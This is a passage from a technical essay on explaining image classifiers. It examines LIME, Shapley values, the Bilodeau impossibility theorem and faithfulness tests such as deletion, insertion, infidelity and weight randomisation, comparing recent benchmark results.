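A user who sees the attributions cannot tell whether the detector needs the frame, and LIME's coefficients and surrogate fit don't help. The constants in LIME's two formulas differ (−1/4 for ALL and 1/2 for ANY), but a picture with highlighted patches does not show them. The user could find out by hiding the frame and running the detector once.

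Shanklin and colleagues describe a similar problem in credit decisions, where US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing an applicant. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice limited to two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either unnamed factor would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either named one, so the attributions are a poor guide to what the applicant should correct, even though they are complete.

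### The impossibility theorem

These examples could be unlucky exceptions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general for a certain kind of question, namely how the score responds when a feature changes slightly. Their theorem has three premises:

1. **The method is complete and linear.** Completeness has its usual meaning, except that the reference can be an average over many inputs. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Shapley values satisfy both conditions, and so do integrated gradients for suitably smooth models.
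2. **The class of possible models is rich.** Whatever behaviour the user wants to test near the current value of the feature, the class must contain models that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks built from ReLU units can do this if they are large enough.
3. **The reference extends outside the neighbourhood being tested.** If the question is about changing a bright pixel by 10%, a black reference satisfies this premise.

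Suppose the user wants to know whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise or lower the score, and decides from the attributions alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "raise", taken for the rising model on which the user does worst. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability of correctly answering "lower" for the falling models. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

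Tossing a coin instead of using the attributions gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "lower" gives 0 and 1. Both strategies reach the limit, so using the attributions is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that have the same attributions but differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. For example, suppose only one pixel affects the score, and its brightness is 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the reference. The table gives the scores of two models, which change linearly between the listed points.

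| Pixel brightness | 0 (reference) | 0.7 | 0.8 (photograph) | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Falling model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Linearity and completeness give the other pixels zero attribution, so this pixel gets the whole difference, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, in both models. If the user, seeing these attributions, answers "lower" with probability h, then specificity is at most 1 − h and sensitivity is at most h, so the inequality follows.

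If the rising model scored 0.5 on the reference instead of 0.2, the pixel's attribution would be 0, although the model would behave as before near the photograph. So a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that brightening the pixel raises the score, or a zero that the pixel has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any attribution can be combined with any local behaviour.

### The image experiment

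Trained networks might be better behaved than the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained ten convolutional networks on each collection, with average accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80% respectively. They then explained 20 test images per network and examined ten randomly chosen pixels in each image.

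To find the right answers, they changed each pixel by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. They tried to predict from the attributions whether brightening a pixel would raise the output more than darkening it, and whether the pixel had a larger effect on the output than 80% of other features.

SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and integrated gradients both performed close to chance. So did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. On some tabular datasets, such as wine measurements, those last three methods did much better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on such datasets were simpler.

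The image results are weak evidence against LIME as people normally use it on photographs, because the version in the experiment used neither superpixels nor masks. Instead, it added random noise to all the pixels of 100 copies of an image and fitted a regression to the pixel values.

The poor performance of the plain gradient also raises doubts about the test. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient can reliably show whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Perhaps 10% was too large a change for the gradient to remain accurate, or perhaps single pixels had so little effect that the right answers depended on minute differences in the output. Smaller changes sometimes left the output unchanged because of the computer's limited numerical precision. The experiment therefore shows that none of these methods predicts the effect of a single pixel well,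 but it does not show that completeness is the cause.

### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity in the theorem refer to the worst model in each group, so one pair of models is enough to prove it. Such models may be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a result about averages. They consider models with scores of the form a × xⁿ − x, where x is a single feature equal to 1 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. A complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these models.

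That result depends on the reference, because the proof assumes reference values that average 0 but whose nth powers average more than 1/2. This rules out a single black reference. With a black reference, the attribution is a − 1 and the slope is na − 1. Their signs differ for about 15% of the models when n is 2 and about 30% when n is 10. In these cases, the attribution usually predicts the sign of the slope better than chance, but it is still unreliable.

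The theorem applies to groups of pixels as well as single pixels, provided that each pixel changes only slightly. The objection that people rarely ask about single pixels therefore does not undermine it. The experiment, however, tested only single pixels.

For superpixel methods, the theorem's most important limit is that it covers only small changes. Hiding a patch replaces it with the reference, which by assumption lies outside the theorem's neighbourhood. In the one-pixel example, the attribution of 0.3 does not help predict the effect of slightly brightening the pixel, but it equals the drop in the score if the pixel turns black.

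Completeness and linearity guarantee this for every feature as long as the features do not interact, but not when they do. The frame's attribution is 1/3 in both ALL and ANY, yet hiding it lowers the score by 1 in ALL and by 0 in ANY. So even for removal, completeness does not secure faithfulness in models whose features interact, which are the models that most need explaining.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This works but can take many queries. In their example, the user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 queries detect such an effect at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features. Questions about removal need far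 fewer, because measuring the effect of replacing one particular patch takes only one query beyond the original score.

### Why no surrogate suits every set of images

LIME's coefficients generally do not add up to the total that completeness requires, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. LIME's limits come from approximating a complicated function with a simple one. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods all do this in some form, differing in the altered inputs they use and in how they measure the error.

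Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If every surrogate of a given kind has an error of at least d on some input, then for any such surrogate that works well on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its largest error is at least d. One such set is the line from the original input to the input on which the surrogate does worst, because the surrogate's error at the end of that line is at least d.

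For the ALL detector, d is 1/3 if the error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores. The linear formula with the smallest worst-case error is −1/3 + (A + B + C)/3, which is off by 1/3 for the empty picture, the complete picture and every picture with two visible parts. LIME's formula, −1/4 + (A + B + C)/4, is exact when one part is visible but off by 1/2 for the complete picture, so testing it only on masks with one visible part would reveal no error.

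The theorem imposes no constraint when d is zero, that is, when a surrogate of the chosen kind can reproduce the model everywhere. A linear surrogate can do this for a detector that scores (A + B + C)/3. Deep networks are rarely so simple, and a low surrogate fit suggests that this network isn't.

How inputs are altered also affects which method appears most faithful. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a small network trained on life-expectancy data, then altered the features each method had ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering these features should hardly affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and hiding one feature at a time did better than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad when the features were set to zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did better when random noise was added instead. In both tests, the better-performing methods were the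 ones built around the kind of change being made.

### When an explanation is informative

An explanation can be completely faithful but useless. For example, an explanation that only repeats the model's score of 0.83 is correct, specific to the image and stable. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* to argue that an explanation should also tell the user something new about the model.

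In Günther and colleagues' definition, the user already knows the model's class, such as decision trees with at most three levels, and its prediction for one input. Many models in the class make the same prediction. An explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. It is *informative* if the remaining models are less flexible as a group. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the group can match random labels on randomly drawn inputs.

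Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends heavily on the class:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function with bounded values | A function whose slopes are limited in size and change at a limited rate |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

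The gradient fails for the large class because a function can have any slope at one point and then change direction immediately. Even a nearly straight function can have tiny, steep ripples, so the gradient reflects a ripple instead of the overall trend. Shapley values use inputs from much further away, but a deep enough tree can match any given Shapley values and still fit any labels on the sampled inputs.

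Günther and colleagues also show that a developer can make a gradient explanation informative by supplying more information with it. If the slopes are limited in size, a guarantee on how much the explanation can vary within a stated distance of the input is enough. A rule that guarantees the same class for every input in a region is informative for trees of any depth. In both cases, the user learns about a whole region instead of a single point.

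Their definition is demanding, because a gradient can correctly give the slope at one point and still count as uninformative, even if the slope is all the user wanted to know. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods also examine the model at other inputs, so it is fair to ask what users can learn about those inputs. But the definition is also lenient. Even a tiny reduction in flexibility makes an explanation informative, so passing the test does not mean that the explanation is useful in practice.

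Günther and colleagues mention LIME as an approximation to the gradient but do not analyse the version that hides superpixels. Their argument about tiny ripples does not apply directly to that version, because LIME's masked images are far from the original and from each other. The underlying difficulty remains, though, because a photograph with 60 patches has 2⁶⁰ possible masks, and a user can infer little from 60 coefficients about the score on any particular mask unless they also know how closely the linear formula fits.

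### What a surrogate can support

A superpixel surrogate takes masks as input, while the classifier takes pixels. Han and colleagues object that LIME therefore does not strictly approximate the classifier, because a function and its approximation need the same kind of input. The inputs match if the function being explained includes the steps that turn a mask into an image. The surrogate then approximates the classifier together with a particular way of segmenting the image and replacing the masked superpixels, and its faithfulness has to be judged against that combination.

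The fit also has to hold for masks that were not used to calculate the coefficients. Han and colleagues note that LIME programs do not seem to set any masks aside for this check, so the surrogate can match the masks it was fitted to without predicting others. By ordinary regression theory, a regression with 60 patches and 150 masks would reach an R² of about 0.40 on those masks even if the score had no linear relation to the patches. With 1,000 masks, the R² would be about 0.06. Testing the surrogate on a few hundred fresh masks avoids the problem.

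If the surrogate passes that test, it supports a specific claim, such as "When each of the 60 patches is randomly either shown or replaced with its mean colour, showing this patch raises the score by 0.30 on average, and the formula's root mean squared error on new masks is 0.05." With that error, the formula can be wrong by more than 0.20 on at most one mask in 16, whatever the classifier. The claim describes a whole set of altered images, and anyone with access to the classifier can check it.

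The statement does not establish whether the classifier needs the patch in the untouched photograph or whether the highlighted patches alone are sufficient. These two questions concern nearly intact and nearly empty images, which LIME's random masks almost never produce. Querying the classifier twice more, once with only the highlighted patches visible and once with only those patches hidden, answers both questions for the chosen replacement. The answers may change with a different replacement, as they did for Sokol and Flach's dog photograph.

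## Tests of faithfulness and how far they agree

A few extra queries can settle a question about one photograph, but to compare explanation methods across thousands of photographs, researchers need tests that a program can run and score by itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, grouped into 41 families.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, a program ranks the parts of an image by their attributions and hides them one after another, starting with the highest. It records the class score at each step and plots it against the share of parts hidden. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and a low area is good because the class score fell quickly. An insertion test starts from a fully hidden image and restores the parts in the same order, so a high area is good. Each step of a deletion test measures comprehensiveness,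 and each step of an insertion test measures sufficiency.

The deletion score depends on the classifier as well as the explanation. The ALL detector needs all three of its parts, so the detector's score drops to 0 as soon as one disappears, and every ranking, even a random one, gets a deletion score of 1/6. The ANY detector needs only one part, so every ranking gets 5/6. Deletion scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of the same image and classifier.

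Deletion and insertion also use only the order of the attributions. Suppose a detector with two parts has the score 0.9 × A + 0.1 × B, and two maps explain the complete image:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of A | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Attribution of B | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Class score as A, then B, disappears | 1, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0 |
| Deletion score | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Insertion score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
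| Infidelity | 0 | 0.10 |

Map 1 is correct. Map 2 gives the two parts almost equal importance, although A matters nine times as much as B. Both maps are complete, and both rank A first, so they get the same deletion and insertion scores. A good deletion score therefore doesn't guarantee that a map correctly shows how much each part matters, even when its attributions are complete.

### Tests that use the sizes

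Infidelity, the last row of the table, does separate the two maps. It measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score:

infidelity = average over altered images of (sum of the hidden parts' attributions − actual drop in the score)²

In the example, one altered image lacks A, one lacks B and one lacks both. Map 2 predicts a drop of 0.51 without A, but the actual drop is 0.9. It predicts a drop of 0.49 without B, but the actual drop is 0.1. Both errors are 0.39. The prediction for the image lacking both is exact, so the infidelity is (0.39² + 0.39² + 0) / 3, or about 0.10.

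The general formula, which Shanklin and colleagues reproduce, multiplies each attribution by the size of the change to that feature. With masks, the change is 1 for a hidden part and 0 for a visible one. For small changes to pixel brightness, the attribution has to be a rate, like a gradient. If it is an amount, like an integrated gradient, the program must first divide it by the pixel's distance from its reference value.

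Infidelity resembles surrogate fit, but the two can rank explanations in opposite orders. For the ALL detector, LIME's surrogate had a mean squared error of 0.063, against 0.208 for the sum of the Shapley values. On infidelity, the Shapley values still score 0.208, but LIME's coefficients score 0.313. The surrogate includes a constant that offsets much of the error, whereas infidelity has no constant and measures every change from the complete image. Infidelity is lowest, at 0.125, when each part's attribution is 1/2, but these attributions add up to 3/2, so they are not complete.

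Infidelity also depends on which altered images are used. If the only altered image is the empty one, infidelity is zero for any complete attributions, including those in Map 2.

Many tests replace the squared error with a correlation between predicted and actual drops. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) divides ten metrics into two groups. Four use the attribution values: faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, monotonicity correlation and infidelity, which the paper rewrites as a correlation. The other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the order of those values.

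A correlation does not depend on the unit, so doubling every attribution leaves it unchanged. In the two-part example, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over the three altered images is 1 for Map 1 and 0.61 for Map 2. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for both, so using it on these images loses the information the test was supposed to capture. If every altered image hides the same number of parts, adding a constant to all the attributions leaves even the Pearson correlation unchanged.

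Guo and colleagues prove that if one explanation has the best possible correlation for every collection of hidden sets, its ranking is also the best on all six order-based tests. The metrics would then agree, but such an explanation does not always exist. In Shanklin and colleagues' model with four features, features 1 and 2 have the largest individual effects, so each must have a larger attribution than 3 or 4. But hiding 3 and 4 together lowers the score more than hiding 1 and 2 together, so the attributions of 3 and 4 must also have the larger total, which is impossible.

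### Images the classifier has never seen

As with LIME, the score in all of these tests may drop because the masked image looks strange rather than because evidence was lost. Masking can even raise the score. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) painted a black rectangle over part of the farmland in an aerial photograph, and the network's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

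Zhang and colleagues measured the damage with the hand-built network from *AttributionLab*, which counts pixels of certain colours. They also built a version that reacts unpredictably to any colour outside its design, as a trained network might. They knew which pixels mattered in both versions, so they could rank explanation methods by their true accuracy and compare that ranking with those from three common tests. The third test, Sensitivity-N, compares summed attributions with changes in the score. The table gives each test's rank correlation with the true ranking.

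| Test | Network that ignores unfamiliar colours | Network that reacts to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When reactions were unpredictable, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. Sensitivity-N, which uses the sizes of the attributions, did best in both versions. But every relevant pixel in this network matters equally, so the experiment cannot show whether Sensitivity-N would detect a map that gets the proportions wrong.

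Trained networks have the same problem. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with replacements that included noise, fixed colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement, while the insertion ranking was much steadier. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, as measured by the network's features. Insertion starts from a fully replaced image, so it favours methods that quickly turn a strange image into one the network can handle.

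The same researchers found that replacements that remove more information also tend to produce stranger images. The network still predicted some class with confidence for most fully replaced images, so these were not empty inputs for it. Inpainting can fill a patch of snow with more snow, so a classifier that relies on snow loses no information. Picard and colleagues instead generate a replacement image for each network that brings the activations just before the final layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and avoiding strange images than the standard replacements did, although the search may not find the best image.

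Vision transformers offer a cleaner way to remove a patch. Blocking it inside the attention calculation keeps the network from using it, so the patch needs no replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares this "attention masking" with filling patches with one of three fixed intensities, in a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

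| What happens to a removed patch | Random map | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's score is nearly the same in every row, but the random map's score varies widely because blacking out any few patches was enough to disrupt the network's output. If the test had used only black patches, Grad-CAM would have seemed hardly better than chance and HiResCAM no better at all. The test set had only 116 scans and the classifier was right on 57% of them, but the gap between 0.512 and 0.336 is far larger than the margin of error.

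### Tests that resemble the explainer

Even if replacing pixels did not create strange images, the choice of replacement would favour some methods. Picard and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers. When the replacement is zero, the methods with the best deletion score are the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, hiding one part of the image at a time, and RISE, which averages scores over random masks. When the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

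Faithfulness tests can disagree about which of two pixels matters more. Suppose the first has a brightness of 0.2 and a weight of 3, and the second has a brightness of 1 and a weight of 1. Setting the first to zero lowers the score by 0.6, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 1, so the second matters more by this test. But adding the same amount of noise to each pixel changes the score three times as much at the first. Methods that multiply the slope by brightness agree with the zeroing test, while those that report only the slope agree with the noise test. In an experiment on life-expectancy data, Han and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network.

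This affects local surrogates directly. If LIME replaces patches with their mean colour and a deletion test hides the same patches in the same way, the test repeats the conditions under which LIME collected its data. Surrogate fit is the extreme case, because LIME fits its coefficients by minimising the same error that surrogate fit measures. A high fit on fresh masks is good evidence that the surrogate predicts the classifier's scores, but no evidence that LIME explains the classifier better than integrated gradients does.

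Guo and colleagues train a network to produce explanations. Their training objective includes the correlation between summed attributions and drops in the score, and they use all ten of their metrics to select the example explanations from which the network learns. The trained explainer achieved the best overall results on those ten metrics across 12 tasks. This shows that a network can learn to do well on the tests, but checking whether its maps are more faithful in other respects would require a test not used in training.

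A partial remedy is to repeat the test with several replacements. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports scores averaged over black, the mean colour and blur. Averaging reduces the influence of any one replacement, but readers cannot tell from the average alone whether the ranking reversed from one replacement to another.

### Retraining without the important pixels

Because masked images differ from those a network was trained on, some tests train a new network on masked images. Hooker and colleagues introduced one such test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in 2019. They removed the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest in each training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the method found pixels that mattered. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods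 did no better than random rankings, and the order of the methods varied between datasets.

However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the explanation describes the original one. Suppose a bicycle classifier relies entirely on the front wheel, and an explanation correctly highlights it. After ROAR removes the front wheel from every picture, a new network can learn to recognise the back wheel and be just as accurate. The explanation then fails the test although it was right about the original classifier. ROAR therefore measures whether the data contain a substitute for the removed pixels, which is useful for choosing features but reveals little about how an existing classifier works.

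The holes can also reveal the class. If an explanation method always cuts out the shape of the bird, the new network can recognise the bird from the outline of the hole. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that later work found that fixed-colour replacements distort the results, which led to ROAD, a test from 2022. ROAD fills removed pixels with slightly noisy values based on their neighbours, so the shape of the hole is harder to detect. It doesn't retrain the network, so it needs much less computation than ROAR, but the original network's reaction to altered images becomes a problem again.

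### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and compared the explanations before and after. According to the survey *xAI-CV* (2025), an explanation method is unreliable if its map does not change when the model's weights are randomized. Some methods failed the check, producing maps that depended more on the edges in the picture than on anything the network had learned.

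Passing is weak evidence, however. A method that ignores the classifier and draws random numbers passes easily because its map is different each time. Klotz and colleagues ran a related check, which compares the maps for two classes and gives a good score if they differ. A random map scored 0.97 out of 1, higher than any of the five real methods.

They also used a newer version of the weight test, which measures how much more disordered a map's values become when the weights are randomized. LIME averaged only 0.22, slightly below the random map's 0.26. Their version of LIME used 15 superpixels, so its maps contained at most 15 different values for any network and had little room to become more disordered. LIME's low score therefore does not necessarily mean that it ignores the weights.

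Maps can also look similar when the calculations behind them differ greatly. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) studies methods that trace the score back through the network and describes each one as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the pixels. Randomising the weights changed the distributions almost completely, but some maps kept a recognisable structure, with a rank correlation of up to 0.454 between the maps for the trained and the fully random vision transformer. This is still a failure in practice because the viewer sees only the map, but it comes from the step that reduces all those paths to one number per pixel.

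### Models and images with known answers

The most direct test of faithfulness is to apply an explanation method to a model whose correct explanation is already known. Researchers establish the correct explanation in three ways, each with a different weakness.

Researchers can set a network's weights by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that they know the correct explanation for certain. But a network that counts coloured pixels is very different from a trained classifier. An explanation method that passes this test may still fail on other networks, though failing it is evidence against the method.

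Researchers can also train an ordinary network on artificial pictures with only one useful feature. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes do not predict the shape, so any importance given to the background counts as an error. The test assumes that the network uses the whole shape, but a corner might be enough to recognise a triangle. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a related test that combines pictures from several classes into a mosaic and checks whether the map places importance on the right tiles. The mosaic test measures only location, so a map can get full marks even if its importance values are in the wrong proportions.

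The remaining option is to measure importance by removing parts from images designed for the purpose, as in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' experiment with artificial birds. This shows how important each part is as well as where it is. But the reference values come from hiding one part at a time, so the Shapley values of 1/2 for the EITHER detector's wheels would count as wrong. The experiment also used 1,500 masks per image for LIME but only 25 for KernelSHAP, which can determine at most about 25 attributions. Its KernelSHAP result is therefore weak evidence about Shapley values.

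### Recent benchmarks

Klotz and colleagues ran the broadest of the recent comparisons that include LIME. They applied five methods and ten metrics to three collections of satellite and aerial images, using ResNet-50 for one collection and ResNet-18 for the other two. Among these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to their contributions. DeepLIFT works similarly but uses the differences between the image and a reference. Occlusion slides a square across the image, hiding the part beneath it.

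The table averages the published results over the three collections. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Faithfulness estimate | IROF | Stability | Random weights | Different class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| LRP | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
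| LIME | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Random map | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The first two columns measure faithfulness. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between attributions and drops in the score. IROF (iterative removal of features) is a deletion test on superpixels that reports the average share of the score lost. All five methods beat the random map on both measures. Occlusion leads on the faithfulness estimate, but the five score almost the same on IROF. The IROF ranking also depends on the images, as Occlusion was the best of the five on one collection and the worst on another. The last two columns belong to the "randomisation" family, yet DeepLIFT ranks first among the five methods on one and fourth on the other.

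LIME's weak results may be due to the type of image. Farmland or forest can fill most of an aerial photograph, so the network still recognises it after LIME hides half the patches. The scores then hardly vary between masked images, which gives the regression little information about which patches matter. LIME also draws new masks for each run, which may partly explain its low stability. Both problems may be less severe for photographs of a single object.

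Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point because it had the best final average across five metrics. Only one of these, IROF, measures faithfulness. The others measure stability, simplicity, agreement with the outline of the labelled area and the effect of random weights. Grad-CAM could therefore have the best average with only an ordinary result on faithfulness.

They also tested the metrics themselves. A reliable metric should give similar results after a tiny change to the image or network and clearly different ones after a change that alters the prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stability metric in the table scored 0.79, the highest of the ten, while IROF scored 0.60 and the faithfulness estimate 0.56. On the collection with the most colour bands, IROF's reliability rose from 0.64 to 0.75 when the researchers hid the least important patches first. In both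 cases, they replaced the hidden patches with the mean colour. They acknowledge that a metric can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure.

*Playing the Network Backward* covers more recent methods and includes KernelSHAP. It tests them on a vision transformer's predictions for 565 photographs in which people outlined the object. The "pointing game" score is the share of photographs in which the map's highest value falls on the object. Pixel flipping is a deletion test, so lower scores are better, and it stops after the first 20% of the steps. AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers, and the Routing Game is the paper's own method.

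| Method | Pointing game | Share of attribution on the object | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.565 | 7.50 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.855 | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Routing Game | 0.825 | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| Plain gradient | 0.361 | 0.411 | 8.08 |

A different method scores best in each column. KernelSHAP's lead in the pointing game is partly due to how the test is scored. KernelSHAP gives each superpixel a single value, so its highest value covers a whole patch, and the test counts a hit if any pixel of that patch lies on the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from the patch, KernelSHAP lost its lead. Pixel flipping may also put it at a disadvantage, because pixels within a patch share one value and their order is therefore arbitrary.

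Only the last column tests faithfulness. A classifier may rely on the background, so a faithful explanation need not match the object's outline. The researchers had also chosen each method's settings for the best agreement with the outlines. When they chose settings for faithfulness instead, the Routing Game's pixel-flipping score improved from 7.48 to 6.78 but was still worse than AttnLRP's.

These reversals are typical. Sarpong and Commey report an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable to support rankings of attribution methods. This is fair for small differences, such as 0.58 against 0.61, but too harsh for large ones, such as the gap between Grad-CAM and a random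 map under attention masking.

### Which test supports which claim

| Claim | Suitable test | What the test uses |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the top-ranked parts quickly lowers the score | Deletion | Order |
| Showing the top-ranked parts quickly restores the score | Insertion | Order |
| The attributions predict how far the score falls when a set of parts disappears | Infidelity | Size |
| Sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops | Correlation between predicted and actual drops | Relative size |
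| A new network would do worse without the top-ranked pixels | Removal and retraining | Order |
| The map depends on what the network has learned | Random weights | The map as a whole |
| The method gives the right answer for this particular model | Model with a known answer | Location or size, depending on how the test is scored |

Results from the tests in the first four rows hold only for the replacement and the set of altered images that the tester used, so a report should name both. Adding a random map to the comparison takes little effort and shows whether the test can detect a bad explanation at all.

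Some claims need a test that is not in the table. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion do not measure whether a map separates one class from a similar one. A patch of fur may raise the scores for "husky" and "wolf" equally, and a deletion test on the husky score would still count it as important. To find out why the classifier chose "husky" over "wolf", a developer can explain the difference between the two scores and run the same tests on that difference. None of these tests measures whether a map helps anyone understand the classifier. Fel (2024) found in *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution maps were of little use to real users in complex cases.

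## Graded importance: from coefficients to what the viewer sees

Deletion, infidelity and the other faithfulness tests score the numbers that an explanation method computes. Most viewers see only highlighted patches or a heatmap, and the importance they read from the picture, its *communicated importance*, may differ from the computed importance.

### Order, difference and ratio

Suppose a bicycle's frame has an attribution of 0.30 and one of its wheels has 0.10. A viewer can read these numbers in three ways:

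- **Order:** the frame matters more than the wheel.
- **Difference:** the frame contributes 0.20 more to the score than the wheel does.
- **Ratio:** the frame matters three times as much as the wheel.

Ranking parts by importance requires only that more important parts get bigger numbers. Comparing them by difference also requires a unit, so that 0.20 is an amount of something. Comparing them by ratio requires a true zero, where 0 means no effect. For example, 20 °C is ten degrees warmer than 10 °C but not twice as warm, because 0 °C is not a true zero.

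With a wide kernel, LIME's coefficients have a unit and a zero, so all three readings correctly describe average effects over the masked images, apart from sampling error, but they may be wrong about the unmasked photograph.

Shapley values also support all three readings, but the readings then describe shares of the difference between the image's score and the reference score. The ratio depends on both the classifier and the rule for dividing the score, which is why the MIXED detector's frame counts as much as three wheels under LIME and four under Shapley.

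The ratio between two parts' importance also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a yes/no classifier works in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The reference has log-odds of −4, part A adds 4 and part B adds 2. The Shapley values for the log-odds are 4 and 2, a ratio of 2. For the probability of "yes", they are 0.62 and 0.24, a ratio of 2.6.

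Readers can misunderstand even a correct total if they confuse differences with ratios. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes a heart patient whose Shapley values add up to −0.19 on the probability scale, and reports this as a risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. Both figures are right, because the average patient's predicted risk is roughly 53% and this patient's is roughly 34%. A reader who sees only "36%" could easily take it for percentage points.

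Grad-CAM's values are harder to interpret. ResNet-50 averages each feature map over the grid and combines the averages with fixed weights. In such a network, Grad-CAM's values add up to the logit apart from a constant, if the program keeps the negative ones. But Grad-CAM normally sets negative values to zero, so a zero can mean either no evidence or evidence against the class. Programs then usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. The viewer can therefore safely use the result only to rank places within one map.

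### From the numbers to the screen

Suppose LIME gives the six leading patches of a photograph coefficients of 0.40, 0.05, 0.04, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.029. The default display highlights the first five patches in the same way and leaves out the sixth. The first patch accounts for 71% of the five patches' total, but a viewer who assumes that all five matter equally would give it 20%.

The display also separates the fifth and sixth patches most sharply, although their coefficients differ by only 0.001. With independent errors and a standard error of about 0.013 for each coefficient, the two patches would swap ranks in almost half of all runs.

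Colouring the patches by coefficient would show that the first one dominates, but it could also make large patches look too important. LIME assigns each coefficient to a whole patch, so a 4,000-pixel patch of sky and a 500-pixel wheel hub that both have a coefficient of 0.10 get the same colour. The sky covers eight times the area, so a viewer who judges by the amount of colour will overrate it. Dividing by area, as XRAI does, would instead make the hub look eight times as important as the sky.

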